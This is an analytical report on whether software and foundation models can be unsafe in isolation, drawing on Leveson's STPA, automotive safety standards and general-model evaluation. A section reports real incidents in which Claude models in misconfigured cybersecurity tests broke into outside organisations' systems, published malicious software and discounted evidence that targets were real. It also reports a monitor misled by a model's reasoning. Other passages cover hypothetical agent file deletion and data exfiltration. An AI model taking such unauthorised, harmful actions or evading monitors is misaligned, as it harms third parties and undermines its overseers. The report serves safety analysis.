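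Leveson and Thomas explain why engineers who study each part separately miss such accidents. Engineers can find the weight of a complicated object by weighing its pieces and adding the results. Studying parts separately works when the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, don't affect each other through feedback, and have interactions that engineers can examine two at a time. The Tupolev's pilots and software did not meet these conditions. The pilots chose high engine power because they expected the reversers to deploy, but the software had blocked the reversers, which made that power dangerous. Engineers could not have measured the danger of the landing by scoring the pilots and the software separately and adding the scores.

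These accidents show that meeting a specification is not enough for safety. They also support calling safety emergent, if this means that safety depends on how the parts interact as well as on the parts themselves. Leveson and Thomas seem to mean this, because they write that controlling an emergent property requires controlling both the components and their interactions. The accidents do not support the stronger claim in Leveson's 2004 paper that statements about the "safety of the valve" are meaningless if they leave out the context of its use.

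The Navy's missile software and the anti-theft device both worked as specified, but an engineer could have found the missile problem with far less knowledge of the surroundings. The missile software's specification had a rule that could fire a live missile when the pilot had selected a dummy, which would have worried a reader who knew nothing about the antenna or even the aircraft, whereas the anti-theft device's specification looks sensible until the reader thinks of ferries.

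It is also unclear how many accidents the premise covers. Leveson and Turner called the Therac-25 accidents "fairly unique" in involving coding errors, since most computer-related accidents arise from errors in the requirements. Leveson later reported that she had never found the code alone to be at fault. This is probably a fair comment on how badly companies write requirements, but it is hard to refute, because an investigator can redescribe almost any fatal coding error as a missing requirement. For the Therac-25, the missing requirement would be that the program must detect late changes to a prescription.

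### From the system down to its parts

The last premise is about how engineers work. McDermid describes a typical procedure that starts from a hazard of the whole system, such as a car losing its brakes. Analysts list the conditions in the software that could produce this hazard, alone or together with other credible conditions. They then ask whether the software could create any of these conditions, either by failing or while working as specified. For each function, they consider what would happen if the software performed it when it should not, did not perform it when it should, or performed it incorrectly. The results become safety requirements for particular parts. McDermid warns that this process depends heavily on judgement, and mentions an estimate that typical analyses find only 80 per cent of hazards.

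Working from the code to the system's hazards is harder. An engineer who has only a braking program can check whether it meets its specification, but cannot tell from it how long the car needs to stop on a wet road. Examining code can still be useful. McDermid describes an analysis of about 550,000 lines of software on the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, which found around 50 anomalies that might have affected safety. The analysts at first examined all the code and only later concentrated on the parts connected with hazards. They still needed to know about the aircraft to judge which anomalies mattered. This is good evidence for starting with the system's hazards, but it does not show that safety engineers can learn nothing from the code.

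People who hear only that software is never unsafe could easily repeat a mistake made by the manufacturer of the Therac-25. The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out the software, on the assumption that testing had reduced programming errors. The analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number. The analysts treated the program as if it could not contribute to an accident, even though the machine relied on software for much of its protection. Leveson has spent much of her career criticising this mistake.

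Leveson is right to set aside minor component hazards such as a valve's sharp edges. But the Therac-25's electron accelerator is also a component, and Leveson describes its raw beam as "dangerous to living tissue". The turntable, filter and interlocks are there largely to control that danger, so an analyst could hardly dismiss it as uninteresting. Whether a component's own hazards matter depends on how large they are and how much the rest of the system has to do to contain them.

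This leaves open whether some program might be more like the accelerator than the valve. Leveson thought none could be, because a program is an abstraction with no energy, but the Dutch case shows that this reason is insufficient. A defender can't distinguish the accelerator from a program by adding that the accelerator is dangerous only when someone switches it on and a patient lies in front of it, because a program also has to be running and connected to something.

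### Malware

Malicious software is a useful test of the whole argument because it is intended to cause a loss. Stuxnet, the best-known example, was built to damage centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* explains that the attack exploited the fragility of the fast-spinning rotors by manipulating their speed and the pressure in the process. Stuxnet also spread to many computers elsewhere that had no such centrifuges attached, where it was largely inert.

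Much of the argument fits Stuxnet. It consisted only of bits, and the same code destroyed equipment in one place and did almost nothing in another. It also did what its developers had specified. Starting from the plant also makes sense, because its owner cannot stop strangers from writing malware but can make the plant harder to damage. Nourian and Madnick (2015), in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems*, applied a method based on system safety to Stuxnet and concluded that designers could have addressed the vulnerabilities it exploited while they were designing the plant's systems.

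The conclusion that the malware itself cannot be hazardous is harder to accept. Leveson defines security vulnerabilities the same way as hazards, and counts deliberate losses as well as accidental ones. On this definition, the hazard at Natanz was that the plant would carry out false commands, and Stuxnet was part of the worst-case environment. This reasoning is consistent, but it means that something can cause the damage without being the hazard. A technician who found a copy of Stuxnet on a laptop at a similar plant would have good reason to call it dangerous, and it wouldn't help them to learn that the word properly applied to the plant.

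An analyst could also learn a good deal about Stuxnet without visiting Natanz. Understanding the code's purpose required knowledge of centrifuges and industrial controllers, but not of conditions at a particular plant on a given day, because the code was designed for a certain kind of equipment, wherever it was installed.

Other malware depends even less on its surroundings to do harm. Ransomware, which encrypts the files it can reach so that criminals can demand payment, would harm nearly any organisation whose computers ran it. It would do no harm on an isolated test machine with no valuable files, so it satisfies the premise that software can be safe in one setting and harmful in another, but nobody would infer that ransomware is neither safe nor unsafe. Langner also warned defenders not to take comfort from Stuxnet's narrow target, because its methods are general enough that people can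 teach and eventually automate them.

### Certifying safety and ascribing danger

The malware examples expose a gap in the argument. Suppose that *c* is a component and *e* is a setting in which people might realistically use it, including the rest of the system. Two statements about the component alone might then be true:

*c* is safe alone: using *c* is acceptably safe in **every** realistic *e*

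*c* is dangerous alone: using *c* is unsafe in **nearly every** realistic *e*

A single bad setting is enough to refute the claim that a component is safe alone, and Ariane 5 was such a setting for the inertial reference software. It is easy to imagine one for almost any program, since somebody could connect its outputs to a machine that those outputs would damage. This is a strong reason not to certify components in isolation, but it is no evidence that a component cannot be dangerous alone. To refute the claim that a component is dangerous alone, someone would have to find many realistic settings in which using it is acceptably safe, and for ransomware they would probably fail.

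Judging a component safe therefore takes more information than judging it dangerous. A cook has to ask about guests' allergies before promising that a dish is safe for all of them, but can know without meeting them that a dish made with death cap mushrooms is unsafe. So even if nobody can certify a component safe by itself, a component could still be dangerous by itself.

Defenders of the claim can reply that the statement about danger is still about systems, since it refers to all the settings in which people might use the component. They are right, so the definitional reading still holds for anyone who reserves the word "hazard" for states of systems. But the evidential reading is weaker, because someone could know the statement is true without knowing which system the component will end up in. The statement also depends heavily on which settings count as "realistic", since hardly any program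 is dangerous if a disconnected computer in a locked room counts, and hardly any is safe if every reckless use does.

The premises also don't show that all components contribute equally to an accident. In her 2004 paper, Leveson discusses an American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. To head for a radio beacon called Rozo, the pilot typed "R", its symbol on the chart, into the flight computer. That letter selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of the mistake, including the captain's haste, the inconsistent charts, the airline's training and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each explains what happened, and she argues that choosing only one may reveal more about the investigator than about the accident.

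This is a good reason for investigators to keep looking after they find one cause, but it does not make the causes equally important or equally easy to remove. Ariane 5 was lost because its software did not suit its trajectory, and engineers could in principle have changed either. The Inquiry Board recommended switching off the alignment function after lift-off, preventing sensors from shutting down in flight, and including the trajectory in specifications and tests, but it did not recommend slowing the new rocket to suit the old software.

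## Whether a foundation model is a component or a controller

In an STPA analysis, a program can be either a controller or something that only supplies information to one. Ariane 5's main computer was, in Leveson's terms, a controller with a false process model when it treated diagnostic data as flight data. A foundation model can play either role, depending on how people use it, and its role affects how much else has to go wrong before it does harm.

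### The control loop

Leveson and Thomas explain the control loop with an aircraft's automatic wheel brakes. The brake computer's goal is to slow the aircraft after landing, and its *control action* is the command to brake. Sensors send back *feedback*, such as how fast the wheels are turning and whether they are bearing weight. The computer uses the feedback to update its process model, which records whether the aircraft has landed, is skidding or has stopped. A decision rule called the *control algorithm* then selects the next command.

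A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not take it when the system needs it, so the brakes stay off after landing.
- The controller takes it when it does harm, so the brakes come on during take-off.
- The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order, so the brakes come on several seconds after touchdown.
- The action stops too soon or lasts too long, so the brakes release while the aircraft is still moving fast.

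Leveson and Thomas say these categories are provably complete. They also require analysts to state the context of each unsafe action, because braking, for example, is dangerous during take-off but essential after landing. They argue that engineers would never have included a command in the design if it were unsafe in every context. This argument applies the system-safety claim to single commands and assumes that engineers chose them.

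A controller's process model can become false because feedback is wrong, late or missing, or because the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback. For example, the anti-skid system can briefly stop the wheels from turning while the aircraft is still rolling. The sensors correctly report a wheel speed of zero, but the computer registers that the aircraft has stopped and does not brake.

A controller can itself be controlled. For example, the pilots command the brake computer, which commands the brakes. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence. A high temperature reading may cause a controller to turn on a fan, but the thermometer does not control the fan because it has no goal and no authority over the fan.

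### A worked example

Suppose a small architecture practice connects a language model to its shared drive and asks it to clear out duplicate files. The model can list, read, move, delete and share files, and it decides each next step after seeing the result of the last. A model set up this way is called an *agent*. An office manager gives it instructions and reads its reports.

STPA starts with losses and hazards. The practice might lose drawings it needs, or a client's confidential plans might reach a stranger. The matching hazards are that the drive holds no recoverable copy of a needed drawing, and that someone without permission can open a client's plans. Both hazards are states of the drive rather than of the agent. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as that the drive must always hold a recoverable copy of every needed drawing.

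The analysts then draw the control structure. The manager controls the agent through instructions and permissions, and the agent controls the drive through its commands. The drive returns file listings and error messages to the agent, which sends the manager a written report. The manager learns about the drive only from that report, a weakness already visible in the drawing.

Next, the analysts check each command for the four kinds of unsafe action.

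| Kind of unsafe action | Deleting a file | Sharing a folder |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken | The agent leaves a copy of a client's plans where outsiders can open it | The agent does not share revised drawings with the builder |
| Taken when harmful | The agent deletes the only copy of a drawing | The agent shares a folder that also holds another client's plans |
| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes an original before it has finished copying it | The agent shares a folder before moving confidential plans out of it |
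| Wrong duration | Does not apply to a single deletion | The agent leaves the folder open after the builder's work ends |

The failure to share revised drawings leads to neither of the hazards on the list, so the analysts have missed a third, that a builder is working from outdated drawings. Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to return to earlier steps because of what they find in later ones.

Finally, the analysts ask how each unsafe action could happen. The agent might delete the only copy of a drawing because two different files have the same name, or because its listing is out of date. These are faults in its process model. It might also have correct information and delete the drawing anyway, because the manager told it to halve the storage bill and it gave that instruction too much weight. This is a fault in the control algorithm. Comparing the files' contents would prevent the mistake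 about names but not the one about priorities. Keeping every deleted file recoverable for a month would limit the damage from both, even if nobody knew much about the model. This safeguard is a good argument for starting with the system, as Leveson advises.

The example is easy because the agent has only a few commands. Many agents can write and run their own programs, so the single command "run a program" covers deleting, sharing and many other things that nobody at the practice has considered. The four categories still cover every case in principle, but the analysts can no longer fill in the table. They also can't assume that someone has already removed the commands that are always unsafe, because nobody chose the commands one by one.

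### When the model is the controller

The practice could use the same model more cautiously by having it list suspected duplicates, which the manager would check before deleting the files. Deletion would then be the manager's control action, and the list would help shape the manager's process model. A wrong list could still cause a loss, but only by misleading the manager, as a faulty gauge can mislead the person who reads it.

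The arrangement is harder to classify if the manager approves four hundred deletions a day without opening any of the files. The control diagram still shows a human controller above the drive, and the manager has the authority to refuse. But the manager's only information comes from the model, so the model is effectively the controller.

Rismani and colleagues studied three systems that differ in this respect. In the Netherlands, developers were designing a linear regression model to warn clinicians that a premature baby might be developing sepsis. The model would inform the clinician, who would be the controller and make the final decision. In Canada, researchers were developing a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and reward, to set insulin doses for people with diabetes. The algorithm would itself be the controller, because no human would approve each dose. The third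 case was text-to-image models that artists use to storyboard videos.

The researchers applied STPA to each system, using published material and contact with people who knew the technology. For the insulin system, they met with two researchers monthly for eight months. They found that the method's main concepts and steps carried over, but that analysts had to adapt them to models that are opaque, act autonomously or produce complicated outputs. The adapted method helped them find hazards that build up from several separate problems and trace each harm to people who could reduce it. These findings are the researchers' own reflections, so they show that the method is workable but not that it finds more hazards than another method would.

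One copy of a model can list duplicate files for a manager to review while an identical copy in another office deletes files from the drive itself. Whether a model is a controller therefore depends partly on the system around it, which supports the system-safety claim. But when the model is the controller, fewer other things have to go wrong before harm occurs. A wrong list does harm only if the manager accepts it, whereas a wrong deletion does harm as soon as the drive carries it out.

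Software was used as a controller long before foundation models, as in the batch reactor. The reactor's programmers were following a written instruction, which an engineer could have compared with what the reactor needed. A foundation model's control algorithm is produced by training rather than written from such an instruction, and it comes with the model into every deployment. Leveson's method derives a controller's requirements from the hazards of a particular system, but the architecture practice bought a controller whose training had already shaped how it interprets feedback and when it stops.

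### What published analyses have covered

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) contains the most detailed application of STPA to an agent. The agent does research inside an AI company, which does not know whether the agent is trustworthy. It can read and change the company's code and browse the web. Mylius took the scenario from an earlier sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that such an arrangement is acceptably safe. Mylius defines the system as the whole company, including the human auditors and the other models that monitor the agent, but not the internet.

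Mylius identified six losses and drew on a list of 18 hazards, then examined one loss, the theft of intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. Mylius focused on four unsafe control actions. In one, the staff in charge are slow to shut the agent down after it tries to send data out. In another, a human auditor reports that malicious work is trustworthy. Testing only the agent could not have revealed either problem. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss, and recommends using it alongside existing safeguards such as tests of a model's capabilities.

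This analysis covers a single hypothetical scenario, so it can't show how often STPA would improve on what companies already do. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months. They found defects, and Google reported that doing the analysis at the start would "likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is stronger evidence that STPA is useful for software, but the figure is Google's own estimate, and the pilot concerned the reliability of a service rather than an AI agent.

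Mylius adopts Leveson's definition of a hazard but doesn't entirely follow her rules for writing one. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to name individual components in a hazard, yet all four of Mylius's hazards begin with "LLM agent", meaning a large language model acting as an agent. A stricter version would be "sensitive code is leaving the company's control", which would also cover leaks by a careless employee. The wording shows how naturally analysts treat the agent's behaviour as the hazard once the agent is choosing the actions.

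Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, took a more general approach. For each part of a control loop, they listed features of AI that could cause trouble. They pointed out that an AI can be the controller or part of the controlled process. They tried the resulting framework on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor online chats.

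Their study covers a simple control loop in day-to-day operation. It does not fully address systems with several AI agents, systems that modify themselves or systems without a single controller. It also uses "loss of control" more broadly than many AI researchers do. In system safety, control is lost whenever a system breaks one of its safety constraints, so the batch reactor counts as an example. The International AI Safety Report, which the study quotes, reserves the phrase for AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A method that works for reactors may not work for such systems, and Barrett and colleagues say that whether it applies to much more advanced AI is an open question.

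They also set aside alignment, which is roughly whether a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend. That is a reasonable limit for one study, but every control loop includes a goal. An analysis that takes the agent's goal for granted leaves out one way an AI controller could be worse than a brake computer.

### Claude models outside their test environment

The same question arises in three real incidents that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, disclosed in 2026. They happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how models broke into the systems of real organisations instead. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without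 internet access, but the test environment, which an outside company had built, was misconfigured and connected to the internet. The models were running without the usual safeguards against misuse because Anthropic wanted to measure what they could do.

In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case. The four cases involved different models and different mistakes.

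| Model | Problem in the test environment | Problem in the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A live internet connection that the instructions denied | Dismissed strong evidence that the internet was real and published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same, and the fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Recognised that the company was real but did not check whether it had permission to attack it |
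| Unreleased research model | The same, and the practice target shut down partway through | Tested whether the internet was real, reached the wrong conclusion and broke into an unrelated system |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, and the command for abandoning the task did not work | Assumed that an outside organisation's machine was part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. This reading has much in its favor, since the testers had asked the models to attack something and had given them false information about where they were. The same actions would have been harmless in a sealed environment, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents. In Leveson's terms, the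 system was in a hazardous state as soon as a model with instructions to attack had a live connection, whether or not the model used it.

The lack of a working way to quit also mattered. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried to abandon the task, and tried seven more times after the command failed. In STPA's terms, the controller issued a safe command and the system did not carry it out. Anthropic also replayed part of the research model's session with new instructions that let it end an impossible task without a penalty. In every replay, it gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

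The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures, because the same company had built all the exercises. The shared supplier explains why all the models had the opportunity to reach real systems, but not what they did once they got there.

In its September assessment, Anthropic put much more emphasis on the models' own faults. It said its July claims about what the models believed had been too strong, because they relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. It now identified two faults: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete it.

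In one of the experiments behind this change, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the original session and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system, whereas in the original session the model had clearly identified such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the fresh copies were asked directly and did not see the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. Some of the difference could come from the original model's reasonable trust in its instructions.

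In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the session from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. If false information had been the only problem, the added evidence should have changed what the model did. The result suggests a fault in the control algorithm as well as in the process model.

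When told bluntly that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. When Anthropic reminded the model to deal only with systems named in the task, it stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier.

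Opus 4.7's process model had a different flaw, which was that it misjudged what the model was permitted to do. The model had already recognised that the company was real, so more evidence of this made almost no difference. It took some action against the company's site in about 69 per cent of unaltered replays. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to about 23 per cent, mostly browsing and other reading, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

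These replays started from sessions that contained many of the model's earlier actions, so the models may partly have been continuing that behaviour. Anthropic also used other models to classify most of the results. It was investigating its own products, though it has arranged for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. Still, in the same simulated exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12 per cent, so the environment can't be the whole explanation.

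The two readings are compatible. TechSpot quotes Anthropic blaming a "failure of operational security" and admitting that its models are not "perfectly aligned". A sealed environment would have prevented the incidents whatever the models were like. Even with the connection open, a model that stopped when it detected real systems would have prevented most of the harm. For a test laboratory, isolation is the better protection because it does not depend on understanding the model.

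Isolation is not always an option, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet there, but the testers had deliberately given it access. A customer who wants an agent to book flights or install software also has to connect it to real systems.

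Even the faults in the models mattered partly because of the system around them. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring programs, which reads records of its models' actions, would have caught Mythos 5. The program flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the claim in the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the records, the program flagged about 50 per cent. The reasoning served as feedback for the monitor, and so passed a false process model from one controller to another. Engineers who tested the model and the monitor separately could easily have missed this.

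### One component or many

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI developers mistake good test scores for safety. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model classifies.) They consider the suggestion that a foundation model leaves fewer interactions to worry about because it does so much by itself. They answer that such a model only seems to be a single part, because it collapses "a vast array of components, inputs, and human discretion into one component".

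The training of Mythos 5 is an example of human discretion. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one of them with early versions of exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. The company suspected that these exercises made the model lazy. Its staff found the version without them much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

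This history supports the system-safety claim in one respect. Kroll and colleagues are right that the analysis should include the organisation that built the model. An investigator with only the finished model could measure its behaviour but would not learn about the choice between the two versions, and so might not see how to prevent the next mistake.

But their description also weakens the claim, because if a foundation model is really many parts and decisions combined, it resembles a system more than a valve. Leveson and Thomas allow systems to contain smaller systems, and if safety is an emergent property of a plant, then by the same reasoning a model could have emergent properties of its own. Operators and valves also have new interactions every day, whereas the decisions that shaped Mythos 5 were made before anyone used it, and every copy carried the result. Investigators could therefore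 study that result in the model, as Anthropic did.

A defender of the claim can answer that the copies carry only a tendency, which cannot cause a loss without tools, permissions and a target. Even so, Kroll and colleagues consider tests of a model's properties necessary but not sufficient.

They reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, and insist that risk arises as components interact in particular systems. Yet in the same paragraph as their remark about foundation models, they describe humans as "often the most hazardous components" of a system. This may be a slip, like Uber's "software hazards", but it is a natural one, because people make choices that the rest of the system carries out. An agent that chooses its own actions does the same. If that is enough to make a person a hazardous component, it seems enough to make the agent one too.

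## Judging a component whose use is not known in advance

Suppliers often have to finish a part before anyone has designed the machine it will go into. A company that makes microcontrollers, the small computers inside brakes and airbags, sells the same chip to many carmakers and may never learn which cars contain it. Carmakers need some assurance that the chip is safe before they buy it, but if safety depends on context, the supplier seems unable to offer any that is useful. The car industry has a procedure for this problem, which is probably the closest precedent for what a developer of foundation models could do.

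### Safety elements out of context

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its explanatory volume, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), has a chapter on the *safety element out of context*, a part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. Normally the carmaker tells the supplier the vehicle's safety goals, design and operating conditions. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), for an out-of-context part the supplier makes "justified assumptions" about whatever information is missing and derives the part's safety requirements from them.

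The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German electrical industry association, describes the procedure for software. The supplier writes a safety manual that records *assumed safety requirements*, which state what the part will do, and *assumptions of use*, which state what the surrounding system must do for the part to meet those requirements. The supplier also gathers evidence that the part meets its assumed requirements. The *integrator*, the company that builds the part into a vehicle, must then check that these requirements match the vehicle's and that every assumption of use is true. If either check fails, the integrator must add other protection or choose another part.

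Suppose that *c* is the component, *R* its assumed requirements and *A* the set of settings in which all the assumptions of use are true. The two companies then divide the work as follows:

The supplier shows: *c* meets *R* in **every** setting in *A*

The integrator shows: this vehicle is in *A*, and *R* covers what it needs from *c*

The supplier's statement about the component is testable, and the supplier can make it before anyone knows where the component will go. It does not show that any vehicle is safe. Safety engineers therefore already accept some claims about parts whose context they don't know, as long as the claims come with conditions.

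ZVEI's example of a program that locks a car's steering column shows where such conditions come from. The program must never lock the steering while the car is moving, but it will do so if it wrongly receives a speed of zero. The analysts add a check that the speed reading has arrived intact. They also require the equipment supplying the reading to meet the standard's highest integrity level, which no change to the program can ensure. If a supplier sold this program as a safety element out of context, that requirement would become an assumption of use. The statement of limits that the Ariane 5 inquiry wanted for every critical device would have served the same purpose.

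The standard also has rules for existing software. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* lists two of them, formal qualification of a component and a *proven in use* argument, which relies on the component's past record. ISO's example of a proven-in-use argument includes an analysis of changes, presumably because a good record is weak evidence if the new use differs from the old one.

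Off-the-shelf parts often have functions that a particular car does not need. The standard allows these functions if the integrator can ensure they stay switched off. Aviation projects may have to remove the unneeded code, but ZVEI points out that this creates a special version of the part, which loses the benefit of the supplier's general approval.

### How quickly the uses multiply

The procedure works best when the supplier can foresee the range of uses. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) report that this is difficult in their experience. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one motor to the rear axle, one to each rear wheel, one to every wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel. A supplier who does not know the layout has to analyse all of these, which is more complex than analysing one actual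 design.

The same failure can have different effects in each layout. If a motor that drives a single wheel cuts out, the car may pull to one side, whereas losing a motor on a shared axle would mainly slow the car down. If the supplier considers five kinds of failure in six driving conditions for each of the four layouts, it has 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 cases to examine.

A foundation model can be used in far more settings than a motor. Suppose an analyst describes each deployment with ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model can browse the web, run programs or see confidential records, and whether a person approves its actions. A single task then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers.

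These counts overstate the work, because many cases are similar and one safeguard may cover hundreds of them. A supplier can also rule out cases by stating assumptions about how the component will be used. The motor's maker could state that the motor is only for a shared rear axle, but it would lose the customers who want one for each wheel. The developer of a foundation model could also restrict its uses, but the model's wide range of uses is much of what the developer is selling.

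### A safety manual for a foundation model

Some assumptions of use would be easy to write. For the agent that clears duplicate files from the architecture practice's drive, a manual could require the drive to keep deleted files for at least a month. It could also require that the agent has no permission to share folders outside the practice, and that the manager can check the drive without relying on the agent's reports. The practice could confirm all this in an afternoon.

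Assumed safety requirements are harder to write, because the developer has to make a promise about the model's behaviour. ZVEI treats a fault in ordinary software as either violating a safety requirement or not. A language model, however, may handle the same request well ninety-nine times and badly the hundredth. The developer's promise would therefore have to be statistical, and it would be reliable only for requests similar to those tested.

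McDermid and colleagues note that in some evaluations, attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeeded in tens of per cent of cases. Safety engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation. But whether the model's failure rate is acceptable depends on how people use it. For example, an office that can recover any deleted file can tolerate an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong one.

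Unneeded functions are a more serious problem. The architecture practice wants a model that can compare files, but the same model may also be able to write malicious software or impersonate a client. In conventional software, a programmer can usually find the code for an unwanted function and block it, but a foundation model has no separate module for impersonation. Developers add filters and train models to refuse certain requests, but these measures are imperfect. Google DeepMind's safety framework includes a stronger level of protection that would prevent all access to a dangerous capability, but according to McDermid and colleagues this is still an open research problem.

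Someone also has to check that the assumptions of use hold. The car industry relies on integrators to do this, and they employ engineers and have a reason to read the manual. Even so, *Safety Element out of Context* (2012), a paper from the engineering society SAE, describes difficulties in applying the procedure across carmakers, their main suppliers and chip makers. ZVEI warns that buyers easily overlook the work the procedure leaves to them.

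A company that builds a medical product on a foundation model could act as the model's integrator. But people also use language models directly, with no integrator between the developer and the user. Experts can also miss a false assumption, as happened in the misconfigured cybersecurity tests of Claude models.

Finally, some users will ignore the manual. An integrator who departs from a car part's manual can no longer rely on the supplier's assurance and has to justify the departure. This works for companies that want their cars to be safe and need to convince others that they are. Someone who wants a model's help with a fraud has no such motive, and someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it. Banning fraud in the terms of use may shift some of the blame to the user, but it doesn't stop the model from helping. The procedure could work for a defined product with a competent integrator,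 but it offers little protection when anyone can use the model for any purpose.

### Evaluating a model without an operating domain

McDermid and colleagues call the assessment of a system in its context of use *downstream safety*, and the assessment of general models by their developers *upstream safety*. They use a humanoid robot to show why context matters. In a care home, the robot needs limits on the force it uses, because frail residents may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance workers, who need to be able to disable the robot's autonomy before they approach it.

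Khlaaf argued in a 2023 paper, posted as a preprint in 2026, that general evaluations cannot replace this kind of assessment. The argument depends on the *operational design domain*, a term from automated driving for a written description of the conditions in which designers intend a system to work properly. A self-driving car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Once designers have specified the highway and the weather, they can list what might go wrong and estimate how likely and how serious it would be. Developers of general models do not specify such a domain, so an assessor would have to consider every application. Khlaaf concludes that the number of applications makes the risks "intractable" to evaluate.

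The paper compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. But regulators also certify engines separately from the aircraft that use them, with operating limits and installation instructions, and an engine certificate is much closer to a safety element out of context.

Khlaaf proposes defining a domain and carrying out a risk assessment for each intended use. The definition covers the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. The assessor chooses an application, works through combinations of the other four elements, and records each hazard with its trigger and possible effects. The assessor then rates the risks and adds safeguards, repeating both steps until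 no unacceptable risk remains. In one sample entry, the training data for a skin-cancer classifier include too few images of some groups, so the classifier may miss cancers on darker skin.

This is a sensible method for a company with a definite use in mind, but it would take a lot of work. Khlaaf lists 8 roles for people, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which make 1,064 combinations for a single application, even without the heading for parts of the system. The sample entries are also weak evidence that the method works for general models in use, because two concern narrow systems (the skin-cancer classifier and a self-driving car's planning software) and the third concerns harm to people who label training data. An assessment organised by intended use could also miss unintended uses, including criminal ones.

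An assessor could never check every application of a component, but might still recognise a serious danger, as with ransomware.

McDermid and colleagues propose using the results of upstream tests to suggest questions for downstream analysis. For example, a developer might find that a model performs badly when its inputs differ from its training data. Engineers moving a self-driving car from France to Germany could then ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether the signs are large enough for the car to detect at the same distance. The upstream result would help the engineers decide what to check, though it would not establish whether the car was safe in Germany. McDermid and colleagues describe the idea as speculative and in need of research.

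### "Meaningless" and "unsafe"

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) is more pessimistic about general models. The paper applies an idea from system safety called the *curse of flexibility*. A bridge designer is limited by the strength of steel, but programmers have no comparable physical limit, so they can keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands the result. The worst problems arise when nobody knows what the software should do or must not do. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case, because even its developers do not understand how large models work inside. Building products on these models also puts more distance between the programmers and the people who know the setting where the product will be used.

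Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and suggests that simpler models may be the better choice for many safety-critical uses. But Dobbe's argument seems to contradict itself. Dobbe writes that without a context "we cannot make any claims on safety", but later answers the question of whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe with "In some ways, yes." If calling a model safe is meaningless without a context, calling it unsafe should be too.

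The contradiction disappears if "unsafe" means that nobody can justify a claim of safety. An engineer who cannot show that a reactor's control program is adequate will refuse to approve it, even without proof that it will cause an accident. Nobody can show that a general model is safe for every use, because nobody can list the uses, and in a safety-critical industry this is reason enough not to rely on it. This reading also fits Dobbe's remark that more general systems enter more complex domains, with "inherent sources of hazard", because such hazards would make safety harder to show. But under this reading, claims about a model's safety in isolation are unsupported rather than meaningless, so evidence might support some of them.

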